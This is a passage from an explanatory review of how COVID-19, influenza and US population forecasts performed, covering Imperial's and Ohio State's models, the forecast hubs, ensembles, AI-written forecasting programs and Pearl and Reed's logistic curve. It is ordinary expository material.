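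The refitted model followed the death curve well, and Rice and colleagues concluded that Imperial's model would have made a good forecast if the team had started with an *R0* of about 3.5. But they chose that value after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that changes to other parameters could also fit the data. Their fit therefore shows that the model could reproduce the first wave, not that anybody could have picked the right parameters in March.

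Their projections of what would happen next are a better test. In a paper they first wrote in June 2020, they projected a second wave of similar size later that year if the government lifted all restrictions, and a slower one if it kept some. Britain kept some and had a severe second wave that winter. Report 9 had also projected a rebound after restrictions ended.

### How far the outputs spread

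CovidSim, the public version of Imperial's code, takes 940 input parameters. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań tested how much uncertainty about these inputs affects the projected deaths. They tried 60 parameters in preliminary runs and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each one a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely. They ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, both with all four suppression measures.

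In the first scenario, with *R0* at 2.4 and a low threshold for distancing, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths. The public code gave 9,500 with its default inputs. The average across the researchers' runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times Report 9's figure. In the second scenario, with *R0* at 2.6 and a high threshold, the default run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but inputs within the plausible ranges could lead to that many deaths in under 200 days.

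The researchers measured this amplification by dividing the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean. The ratio averaged about 20% for the inputs. For deaths it was 61% in the first scenario and 39% in the second, so the code magnified the uncertainty about threefold in the first and twofold in the second.

Exponential growth explains much of the effect. An epidemic that grows at a rate of 0.20 a day multiplies about 400-fold in 30 days. At 0.22 a day it multiplies about 735-fold, so a 10% increase in the growth rate leads to over 80% more cases after 30 days.

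Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people isolate. The last two depend on behaviour, which modellers could not look up in clinical data.

Even these wide ranges did not include Britain's actual deaths, and simulated deaths rose too late in both scenarios. The researchers had kept *R0* and the policy thresholds fixed, so their ranges did not allow for errors in either.

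### The Ohio State forecast

Ohio's health department used a much smaller model, which a team at Ohio State University built in March 2020. Ohio State University's *Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Subsequent Hospital Burden in Ohio* (2020) sets out its equations. People form a network, and each person has links to a limited number of contacts. An infectious person infects each contact at a rate *β* and recovers at a rate *γ*. Quarantine or distancing cuts the link to each contact at a rate *δ*. The virus crosses a link only if infection happens before recovery or separation, and the chance of that is *β*/(*β* + *γ* + *δ*). In the simplest version of the model, a person with *μ* contacts on average therefore gives

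*R0* = *μ* × *β* / (*β* + *γ* + *δ*).

For example, with 10 contacts, an infection rate of 0.05 a day, a recovery rate of 0.10 and a separation rate of 0.05, *R0* is 2.5. If the separation rate rises to 0.35, *R0* falls to 1 and the epidemic stops growing.

The team fitted the model to the dates when confirmed patients fell ill. Fitting it did not require knowing how many people in Ohio were susceptible or infected, which was an advantage when few people could get a test.

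On 26 March, Ohio's health director, Amy Acton, presented the results. Zuckerman reported in *6,000 coronavirus cases per day? 8,000?* that the researchers expected a peak in two to four weeks, with 6,000 to 10,000 new symptomatic cases a day and 100,000 to 300,000 in total. Acton said that closures and distancing had already reduced the impact by 50% to 75%.

That peak did not come. Joseph Tien, a mathematician who helped lead the team, later described a sudden break in the case curve around 17 March, which he said was almost certainly due to social distancing. When the team fitted the newer data, the forecast dropped. Cases then stayed nearly level for months, which he calls "not typical behavior for an epidemic". The break came before Acton's presentation, but cases enter the records days after people fall ill, so the data behind the forecast probably showed little of it.

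The Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared this model with IHME's curve fit. Its economists found that Ohio State's long-range forecasts from March were no better than IHME's, and that both models missed the "second hump" of the epidemic. The comparison was imprecise because it used charts of different quantities, Ohio's cases for one model and American deaths for the other, and the economists said they were not running a "horse race". Still, it shows that modeling transmission was not enough to make a forecast good several months ahead.

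According to the economists, a curve fitter can next look for a function with two humps and fit that instead, while a forecaster with a mechanistic model has to ask which part of the mechanism failed. That is harder but can lead to a better understanding of the epidemic.

### The missing mechanism

The Ohio State model used a constant separation rate *δ*, just as the basic equations use a constant *β*. Neither model included people's tendency to meet fewer others when deaths rise and return to their usual habits when deaths fall.

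Suppose *R0* is 2.4, and people become more cautious as daily deaths, *D*, increase, so that each infectious person infects 2.4 / (1 + *D*/100) others. At 100 deaths a day, each infects 1.2 others and the epidemic grows. At 140 deaths a day, each infects one other and growth stops. Above 140 the epidemic shrinks, so daily deaths hover around that level while most of the population is still susceptible. Because deaths follow infections by several weeks, people react late, and infections overshoot, fall, and rise again when people relax. In the basic model, which leaves out this change in behavior, the same disease would have one peak and infect 88% of the population.

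British data fit the first wave of this pattern. Rice and colleagues cite antibody tests from June 2020 that found about 5% of people had been infected, and their own best fit suggested about 10%. Both are far below the 58% at which infections peak in the basic equations when *R0* is 2.4. The first wave therefore ended because people had fewer contacts, by law or by choice, and almost everybody could still catch the virus afterwards.

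Report 9 did include one kind of response. Its simulated government turned distancing on and off as critical-care cases rose and fell, which produced a series of waves. But the team had to choose that rule themselves. To forecast real behaviour, they would have needed to know how strongly and how quickly people react to a given number of deaths, and how soon they tire of being careful. Early data give little information about any of these. The Ohio State team handled the problem by changing the model's parameters as the state introduced and then eased restrictions (KhudaBukhsh, Bastian and colleagues, 2023, *Projecting COVID-19 cases and hospital burden in Ohio*). These updates keep a model current but do not predict the next change. *Sources, diffusion and prediction in COVID-19 pandemic* adds that compartmental equations describe whole populations, so modellers cannot use them to test arbitrary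 scenarios about individual behaviour.

People also respond to the forecasts. Imperial's team reported that its results had informed policy in Britain and elsewhere in the preceding weeks. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine announced plans to triple hospital and intensive-care beds the day after Acton's presentation. Acton compared epidemic modelling to hurricane forecasting, where estimates improve as the storm approaches. Unlike a hurricane, though, an epidemic can weaken because people have prepared for it. A forecast may therefore turn out too high because it alarmed people, or too low because it reassured them.

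### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

Later in the pandemic, modellers dealt with unpredictable behaviour by making assumptions about it instead of trying to predict it. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked several teams to run their own models on the same assumptions. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant of the virus. Between four and nine teams, most of them using compartmental models, projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. The Hub then formed an ensemble by averaging the probabilities the models gave to each outcome, so the ensemble's range is wider when the models disagree.

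Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared the Hub's 14 published rounds of projections with what happened. They could test 19 of the 28 pairs of high and low assumptions against later data, and in 14 of those the true value lay between the two for most of the period. New variants were a bigger problem. In seven rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub never released one further round because Omicron made it out of date so quickly.

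To judge the models separately from their assumptions, Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios closest to reality and the weeks before an unexpected variant took over. That left 31% of the weeks projected across all scenarios. Over these, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of the outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, while the typical individual model's contained about 40%. The ensemble's weighted interval score, a measure of error, was lower than that of a "no change" baseline by 46% for cases, 39% for admissions and 58% for deaths. In some rounds, however, the ensemble did worse than the baseline.

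They also compared the Hub's ensemble with other teams' four-week-ahead forecasts. The Hub's WIS was about 1.5 times as high for cases, 1.4 times for admissions and twice as high for deaths. Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The four-week forecasters had newer data for most of the period, while the Hub was scored on the scenarios that best matched what happened, which were chosen after the fact.

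The results varied greatly between rounds, and good assumptions did not always lead to good projections:

| Rounds | How the assumptions fared | How the projections fared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Failed once the Delta variant, which they had not included, took over | Rounds 2 to 4 were about average before Delta took over |
| 6 and 7 | Held for Delta's transmissibility | Missed the timing and size of the Delta wave; worst scores of any period |
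| 11 and 12 | Held for Omicron's transmissibility and severity | Followed the wave closely for three months |
| 13 | Held for how fast immunity fades | Poor, and worse with each added month of lead time |
| 14 to 16 | Held for booster uptake in round 14 but not in 15 or 16 | Anticipated later waves and their rough size, but not their timing |

The Omicron rounds were the Hub's best. For cases and admissions they even beat the four-week forecasts, although they looked up to three months ahead. The teams had early data from South Africa, and Howerton and colleagues suggest that fairly stable behaviour also helped, as did Omicron's ability to infect many people who had some immunity. The Delta projections failed even though the scenarios had the right range for how easily the variant spread. Likely reasons include vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people relaxing during a lull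 in early summer, which the scenarios had not included.

Projections were usually less accurate when their assumptions failed. When the evaluators dropped the weeks after an unexpected variant took over, scores improved or stayed the same in 64 of 84 comparisons, though shorter lead times explain part of this. But the scenarios closest to reality gave the best scores in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the rest, a projection that used less accurate assumptions, or that continued past the arrival of a new variant, did at least as well, so the ensemble was sometimes accurate even though its assumptions were wrong.

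The Hub had the most trouble forecasting rising infections. Its ensemble correctly classified a trend as rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that assumed the current trend would continue. It identified only 24% of the increases in infections, admissions or deaths. Health officials most need warning of increases, because they then have to add staff and beds or bring back restrictions.

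## Head-to-head tests of COVID-19 forecasts

The Cleveland Fed's economists could compare IHME's curve fit with Ohio State's model only loosely, because the two teams had forecast different quantities. A fair test needs many teams to forecast the same numbers for the same dates. From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected such forecasts every week. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. More than 90 academic, industry and independent groups contributed. Researchers in Germany, Poland and later the rest of Europe built similar hubs.

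### How the US Forecast Hub worked

A team might forecast how many deaths California would report in each of the next four weeks. For each week, it gave a median and the two ends of eleven prediction intervals, or 23 numbers in all. The Hub began with deaths and added cases in July 2020. It asked for forecasts rather than projections, so teams were supposed to allow for every way that policy and behavior might change, but most models made some assumption about both. Only 7 of the 28 models in the Hub's evaluation of death forecasts explicitly assumed that social distancing would change.

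Teams had to submit their forecasts before anybody knew the outcome, so unlike the researchers who refitted Imperial's model, they couldn't pick a parameter afterwards to match the deaths.

The organizers added two forecasts of their own. Their baseline repeated last week's count for every coming week, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. Their ensemble combined all the teams' forecasts, at first by averaging each of the 23 numbers across teams and from late July 2020 by taking the median. If five teams' central forecasts are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 400, the average is 172 and the median is 120, so a single extreme forecast affects the median much less.

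### Forecasts of deaths

The Hub's evaluation of death forecasts covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and lead times of one to four weeks. It scored each model by relative WIS, the ratio of the model's weighted interval score to the baseline's, adjusted because teams skipped different weeks and states. The baseline therefore scores 1.

The ensemble scored 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the "no change" baseline, and no single model did as well. Counting the ensemble, 18 of the 27 models compared with the baseline beat it. The seven best individual models scored 0.75 or less. Some had mechanistic components and others were close to curve fits. Three of the seven used no data beyond reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so extra data weren't necessary for a good score.

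The ensemble's main strength was consistency. It ranked in the top half of models for more than 85% of its forecasts, and it alone beat the baseline in every location. But it made the best forecast less often than any other model, because when an extreme forecast turns out to be right, the median is rarely close to it. Its margin over the baseline varied a lot between locations, with a relative WIS of 0.4 in New York and 0.9 in Vermont.

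Errors grew with lead time. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. At 20 weeks the error was three to five times as large as at one week, though only two teams forecast that far ahead for all 50 states. Much of the extra error at long lead times came from forecasts that were too low, because the models gave too little weight to the chance of another wave. The baseline also got worse, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 at one week ahead to 19 at four weeks. Next week's deaths are usually close to this week's, so a forecast of "no change" is harder to beat over a few days than over a month.

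Models, including the ensemble, generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. Judging models only on weeks like these would reward a model that predicts a turning point every week and is eventually right.

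### Forecasts of cases

Case forecasts did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Only 7 of 22 teams' models beat the "no change" baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The ensemble was among the seven, but its 95% intervals contained fewer than half the outcomes while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the highest error of any, and in most places the actual count fell outside the 95% interval even one week ahead.

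Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks by whether an epidemic was growing, peaking, shrinking or at its low point. Teams forecast an increase most often at the peak, when cases were about to fall. The baseline always predicts a flat line, but it outscored most teams during growth and decline because its intervals were wide enough to include some of the change, while most teams' intervals were too narrow.

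*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) compared the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 51 models that forecast cases four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to January 2022. The two baselines were a "no change" forecast, with a MAPE of 48%, and a straight line continuing the trend of the previous two weeks, with a MAPE of 54%. About two-thirds of the models did worse than "no change", and about one-third did worse than the straight line.

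| Wave | Error of "no change" | Lowest error of any model | Models that beat both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31% | 14% | 4 |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37% | 5% | 13 |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74% | 32% | 32 |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47% | 28% | 17 |

The best model was of a different type in each wave, and Chharia and colleagues found that every type had successes and failures. Such rankings can mislead. A machine learning model from the company IQVIA, which has the 5% error in the table, also came first by a wide margin over the whole period, where the next model's error was 31%. But the team stopped submitting after the second wave, and its forecasts covered a short stretch in which cases never switched between rising and falling.

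### Why cases were harder than deaths

The three evaluations differ both in what the teams were forecasting and in how the evaluators scored them:

| Evaluation | Quantity | Score | Models that beat "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub's evaluation of deaths | Deaths | WIS | 18 of 27 |
| Lopez and colleagues, states | Cases | WIS | 7 of 22 |
| Chharia and colleagues | Cases | MAPE | About a third of 51 |

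On the same score, about a third of models succeed at forecasting cases, compared with two-thirds for deaths. Scoring the case forecasts by MAPE instead hardly lowers that share. The quantity forecast therefore seems to matter more than the score, although the periods and sets of models also differ somewhat.

The choice of score did change which periods looked bad. MAPE measures error as a percentage, so a modest miss produces a large score when there are few cases. The "no change" forecast had its worst MAPE of the four waves in the third, which included the lull of early summer 2021. By WIS, which is in units of cases, June 2021 was one of the easiest times to forecast.

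Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most people who will die in two weeks have already tested positive, so a model can work forward from known cases. Routine health data contain no similar early signal for cases. Lopez and colleagues cite mixed results from using wastewater measurements as that signal, and only modest gains from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* directly tests this explanation with two models of deaths built with the same software. One estimated how fast infections were spreading from past deaths alone and continued that trend. The other took reported cases, assumed that a fixed share of those people would die, and spread the deaths over the weeks that usually pass between a positive test and a death. Two weeks ahead, the model that used only deaths had 79% more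 error than an ensemble of other teams' models, and the one that used cases had 22% more. Using cases helped for about as long as the cases that would lead to the deaths were already in the data. At three and four weeks ahead, the second model got worse because it increasingly needed forecasts of future cases.

### A comparison on equal terms

The hubs show which models did well but not why. Teams chose their own data, changed their methods and described them only briefly, so a good result might come from the type of model, the data or the skill of the team. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, removed most of these differences by running five models themselves on the same data. They forecast cases one and two weeks ahead in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York, once a week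 for a year from March 2020. Each forecast used only the previous two months of case counts.

Three of the models were statistical. SARIMA predicts each value from recent values and recent forecast errors. Prophet, an open-source forecasting program, fits a trend made of straight segments. A Gaussian process treats counts close in time as similar and learns from the data how quickly the similarity fades.

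The other two, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, were mechanistic and used the renewal equation:

expected new infections today = *R* × (*w1* × yesterday's infections + *w2* × those of the day before + ...)

*R* is the number of people each infected person currently infects, and the weights *w* give the share of those infections that happen one day later, two days later and so on. Suppose *R* is 1.5, and 60% of transmission happens after one day and 40% after two. If there were 100 new infections yesterday and 80 the day before, the equation gives 1.5 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80) = 138 infections today. The weights come from studies of who infected whom, and the modeler estimates *R* from recent cases.

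The Gaussian process was the most accurate in all six states and Prophet the least accurate overall. SARIMA and the two renewal models fell in between. In two-week forecasts, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that the statistical models were at least as accurate on average as the mechanistic ones.

They also tested how well each model flagged surges, which they defined as a rise in cases of 25% or more in a week. The score is the chance that the model gave a higher surge probability to a randomly chosen week with a surge than to a randomly chosen week without one, so random guessing scores 50%.

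| Model | Type | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Statistical | 82% | 78% |
| Gaussian process | Statistical | 79% | 74% |
| SARIMA | Statistical | 77% | 70% |
| EpiEstim | Mechanistic | 76% | 68% |
| EpiNow2 | Mechanistic | 73% | 66% |

Prophet was the best at warning of surges but had the worst overall accuracy, so a hospital preparing for surges might reasonably choose it, while a statistician concerned with overall accuracy might prefer another model.

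Banholzer and colleagues note that they worked after the fact with corrected data, while real-time forecasters see incomplete counts, and that they tested no full compartmental models or ensembles. They also note that their score weights a given percentage error the same at high and low case counts, and that it treats underestimates no more harshly than overestimates, although officials may care more about underestimates. They still recommend mechanistic models for questions about vaccines or new variants.

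The test also gave the mechanistic models little chance to use their strengths. Banholzer and colleagues point out that both types rely entirely on past counts and assume that the recent trend will continue. Over two weeks, a renewal model with *R* held at its latest value is close to an exponential curve. It differs from a curve fit mainly in how it estimates the growth rate, and it does not represent a coming lockdown or a new variant.

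### Model structure in the European hub

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub provided a larger sample, with less control over how each team worked. In *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues studied forecasts of deaths in up to 32 countries. The error of mechanistic models varied the most of any type, from less than that of the Hub's ensemble to three times as much. This may be partly because a mechanistic model has more assumptions to get right than a simple time-series model.

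*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* covers 181,851 predictions of cases and deaths from 47 models between March 2021 and March 2023. The researchers sorted the models into five groups: agent-based (which simulate individuals), mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical and other. Some groups looked better than others at first. But a team that forecast only in a calm period has an easier task than one that forecast through Omicron, as the IQVIA model showed. The researchers therefore estimated how hard each prediction was from the country, the date, the state of the epidemic and the lead time. After they adjusted for this, little systematic difference between the groups remained.

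Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, but the researchers call this a weak signal. They also say they had few independent models and probably didn't adjust for everything that made a forecast hard. With 47 models in five groups, a moderate advantage for one type could easily go unnoticed. Much of the variation in accuracy remained unexplained, so most of the difference between good and bad teams comes from something other than these categories.

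### Human forecasters

The German and Polish study also asked people to forecast without a model. From October 2020 to March 2021, 32 volunteers, 17 of whom called themselves experts, drew their forecasts in a web application. The researchers averaged these into a crowd forecast and compared it with forecasts from their own models and from an ensemble of the other teams' models.

For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd had 11% less error than the ensemble, and the renewal model had 40% more. For deaths, the crowd had 26% more error than the ensemble, slightly worse than the model that worked from reported cases. People seem to have been good at predicting cases but less good at working out how many deaths would follow.

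Forecasts for Germany in November 2020 illustrate where the difference came from. A partial lockdown began on 2 November, and stricter criteria for testing followed on 11 November. Cases stopped rising, which no method predicted. The renewal model continued the exponential growth and overshot the most. The crowd adjusted fastest, possibly because its members had followed the news.

The crowd was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained only 55% of case counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The sample was small. A typical crowd forecast combined six people's predictions, most volunteers left after one round, and the only two who took part every week were study authors. The crowd forecast was also an average of several forecasts, while each of the researchers' models produced a single one.

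Human forecasts can also mislead officials. If volunteers expect a lockdown, they will forecast fewer cases, and an official who sees the low number might decide that no lockdown is needed. A projection that assumes no new restrictions avoids this problem.

*Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compares influenza forecasts from experts and a model for the 2024–25 season in Pennsylvania. The H3 type caused 40% of cases, a result to which the experts had given a probability of 0.25 and the model 0.06. When they forecast the season's peak in hospital admissions, the experts also considered how well the vaccine matched the virus and falling vaccination rates, which the model did not use. These results cover one state in one season, so they can't settle much.

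### Why ensembles did well

The ensemble did well partly because the average of several forecasts can never miss by more than the individual forecasts do on average. Averaging reduces the error only to the extent that forecasts that are too high offset forecasts that are too low. Suppose 100 people are admitted, and two models forecast 80 and 130. They miss by 20 and 30, an average of 25, but their mean forecast of 105 misses by only 5. If they forecast 120 and 130 instead, they again miss by 25 on average, and so does their mean forecast of 125.

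The US ensemble did poorly during surges because most models were too low at the same time, so their errors didn't cancel. A mediocre model can improve an ensemble if its errors differ from those of the other models. In the German and Polish study, the model that forecast deaths from cases was less accurate than the ensemble, yet adding it would have improved the ensemble at every lead time. This is a reason to combine mechanistic models, curve fits and human judgment, even if none of them is the best alone.

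Weighting models by their past accuracy helped little. For deaths, the US Hub's organizers found that more complex ensembles brought modest gains but less stable results. For cases, Lopez and colleagues found that a weighted ensemble did no better than the simple median, probably because there was little history from which to learn the weights and because teams joined and left.

### Influenza rounds and AI-written models

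COVID-19 was new, and governments kept changing the rules. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* argues that social and political responses limit forecasts to short lead times, and that these responses matter more for emerging diseases than for seasonal ones. Seasonal influenza is therefore a useful comparison, and the CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, for about a decade.

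*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* similarly found that no type of model was consistently the best. Statistical models generally beat mechanistic and machine learning models in the seasons when teams forecast influenza-like illness, but not consistently in more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, which fits the European finding that the type of model matters less than other factors.

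Rankings can also change quickly. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports on Influpaint, which adapts an AI method for filling in missing parts of images. Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 models by average WIS in 2023–24. After its developers improved it, it ranked 1st of 36 by average WIS in 2024–25, but only 11th by relative WIS.

The latest entrants are forecasting programs written by AI systems. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system in which a language model writes a program, the system scores it on past data, and the language model repeatedly rewrites the promising versions. To forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions throughout the 2024–25 season, the system repeatedly searched for the program that did best over the previous six weeks and used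 it for the next forecasts. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble. The researchers also gave it short descriptions of eight existing models, and its versions of six beat the originals. The strongest models from human teams that season included time-series methods, machine learning and renewal equations, so curve fitting and mechanistic models were again both competitive.

The Google test was retrospective, and Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced the system's advantage to data revisions. Google's system used corrected admission counts, while the hub's ensemble had been built on the counts first reported. Hospitals report late, and health agencies revise their counts for weeks. If a state first reports 60 admissions and later corrects this to 100, a team forecasting at the time sees a sharp fall that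 never happened.

Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised. Google's system and the ensemble were equally accurate where the revision was 1% or less, but Google's system had 31% less error where it was more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 cases compared, all with large revisions, accounted for a fifth of the total gain. Without the corrected data, Google's system would roughly have matched the ensemble, which few individual models manage. Banholzer and colleagues also used corrected data, but they gave it to all five models, so this is less of a problem for their comparison.

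Google then entered a real-time test, which rules out this kind of leak. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of submitting a revised system's forecasts to the hubs throughout the 2025–26 season. The system combined several AI-written programs into an ensemble instead of picking the one with the best recent score, and it ranked first on the leaderboard for all three diseases it covered. Bracher and Funk see no conflict with their own result, because Google had changed the method substantially and models' relative performance can vary a lot between seasons.

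## Pearl and Reed's logistic curve against cohort-component projections

Demographers forecast decades ahead, whereas COVID-19 forecasters rarely looked beyond a few weeks. In the United States, demographers can check their forecasts against a census every ten years. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University published a logistic curve fitted to the country's past census counts. In 1927 Pascal Whelpton, a demographer at the Scripps Foundation in Ohio, projected the same population from births, deaths and migration.

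### A growth law with a ceiling

Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints long passages of the 1920 paper. Pearl and Reed began by warning that no curve, however well it fits the censuses, reveals the law behind population growth. They therefore started from a hypothesis. In an area of fixed size, they proposed, growth depends on how many people already live there and on how many more the area could support. In a thinly settled country people have many children, urge friends abroad to join them and attract strangers. As the country fills up, all of these forces weaken. In symbols,

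yearly increase = *a* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*),

where *y* is the population, *L* is the ceiling and *a* is the growth rate of a nearly empty country. A population at a quarter of its ceiling grows at three-quarters of the rate *a*, and one at half its ceiling grows at half that rate. The solution is a logistic curve, and with Pearl and Reed's constants it is

*y* = 2,930,300.9 / (0.014854 + exp(−0.0313395 × *x*)),

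with *x* in years since 1780. The exponential term shrinks towards zero as the years pass, so the population approaches 2,930,300.9 / 0.014854, or about 197 million.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had published the same equation in the 1840s and named the curve, but other researchers had forgotten his work. Verhulst acknowledged that any number of assumptions about how growth slows were possible and said he had chosen the simplest.

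The logistic has more of a mechanism than IHME's bell curve, because it includes a reason for growth to slow. But it contains no births, deaths or ages, and Pearl and Reed estimated its ceiling entirely from census counts, not from farmland or food supply. Their curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, which were 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million. Prasse and colleagues' formula for the ceiling of a logistic through three equally spaced counts gives 197.3 million for these.

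Early in an epidemic, that formula greatly magnifies small errors. It doesn't here, because growth had already slowed a great deal by 1910. If the 1910 count had been 1% higher, the ceiling would have risen by only about 3%. The data therefore determined the ceiling fairly well, provided the population was following a logistic curve.

That assumption also fixed the rest of Pearl and Reed's curve. The population reaches half its ceiling in 1914, when it is growing by about 1.5 million a year. After that, the yearly increase has to shrink as fast as it grew, just as deaths had to fall as fast as they rose on IHME's curve.

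### The curve against the census

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, checked the curve after thirty years and fitted a new one to all the censuses from 1790 to 1940. The table compares both curves with the census counts. The counts from 1950 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which add about half a percent to the total.

| Year | Curve of 1920 (millions) | Refit of 1940 (millions) | Census (millions) | Error of the 1920 curve |
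|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 | −1.8% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 | −23% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 | −34% |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 331.4 | −43% |

The curve was very accurate for forty years. Its error in 1930, twenty years after the last census used to fit it, was smaller than the errors of many of the one-week forecasts in the previous sections. It then failed badly, and by 1970 the country's population had passed the curve's upper limit.

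Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" changed the conditions of growth, and that they would fit a new curve if one did. In 1940 they were unsure whether the 3.7% miss was a passing fluctuation or a new trend, and they fitted a new curve partly "as a token of good faith". It lowered the ceiling from 197 to 184 million and followed the 16 past censuses more closely, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million for the old curve. But its forecasts were worse than the old curve's at every later census. The new fit included the 1930s, when the birth rate was unusually low, so the Depression affected its estimate of the ceiling.

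Pearl also fitted a logistic curve to the world's population. Time's *Flattened Population* reported that the population would level off at 2.6 billion in about 160 years. It passed that number in the early 1950s.

### The cohort-component method, from Cannan to Whelpton

In *The Probability of a Cessation of the Growth of Population in England and Wales* (1895), the English economist Edwin Cannan argued that every builder and town council already forecasts population, so the only choice is whether to do it on a sound principle. Unlike Pearl and Reed, he projected each age group separately. He assumed that every future decade would have as many births as 1881–1890, which implies a falling birth rate while the population grows. He also assumed that each age group would lose the same share of its members to death and emigration as it had in the 1880s.

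Langford, in the encyclopedia entry *Cannan, Edwin*, calls Cannan's projection the first cohort-component projection. Cannan was right, against the opinion of his time, that the birth rate would go on falling. But by 1911 the population was 7% above his projection, and by 1916 it had passed the highest level he thought it would ever reach.

Whelpton developed the procedure that demographers now use. *Cohort-component population projections*, a guide from the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population, derives it from a simple identity: the later population equals the present one plus births and immigrants, minus deaths and emigrants. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* gives the steps for a five-year projection:

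1. Count the population by sex and five-year age group.
2. Multiply each group by the share expected to survive five years. The survivors become the next older group.
3. Add or subtract net migrants in each group.
4. Multiply the average number of women in each childbearing age group by an assumed birth rate, and add up the births.
5. Divide the births into boys and girls, and multiply by the share expected to survive. These children are the new youngest group.
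6. Repeat from the new population.

The arithmetic of a cohort-component projection matches how a real population changes, so it adds little error of its own. The hard part is choosing the birth, death and migration rates.

### Population momentum

A small example shows what the cohort-component method can do that a logistic curve cannot. Suppose a country has 120 people aged 0–24, 100 aged 25–49 and 60 aged 50–74, and nobody lives past 75 or migrates. Over 25 years, 98% of the youngest group survive into the middle one, and 95% of the middle group survive into the oldest. Each person aged 25–49 has an average of 0.9 children who are alive at the end of the period.

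| Age | Now | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 120 | 90 | 106 | 79 |
| 25–49 | 100 | 118 | 88 | 104 |
| 50–74 | 60 | 95 | 112 | 84 |
| Total | 280 | 303 | 306 | 267 |

In the first step, the 120 people in the youngest group become 118 in the middle group, while the 100 in the middle group have 90 children and become 95 in the oldest. The total rises to 303. Fertility is below replacement from the start, because 100 children become 98 adults, who have only 88 children. The population still grows for 50 years because larger generations move into the oldest group, which began with only 60 people. Then smaller generations replace them and the total falls by 13%.

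Demographers call this kind of growth population momentum. A forecaster can't detect it from the totals alone. The logistic curve through 280, 303 and 306 levels off at 306, so its forecast for the next step is 15% too high.

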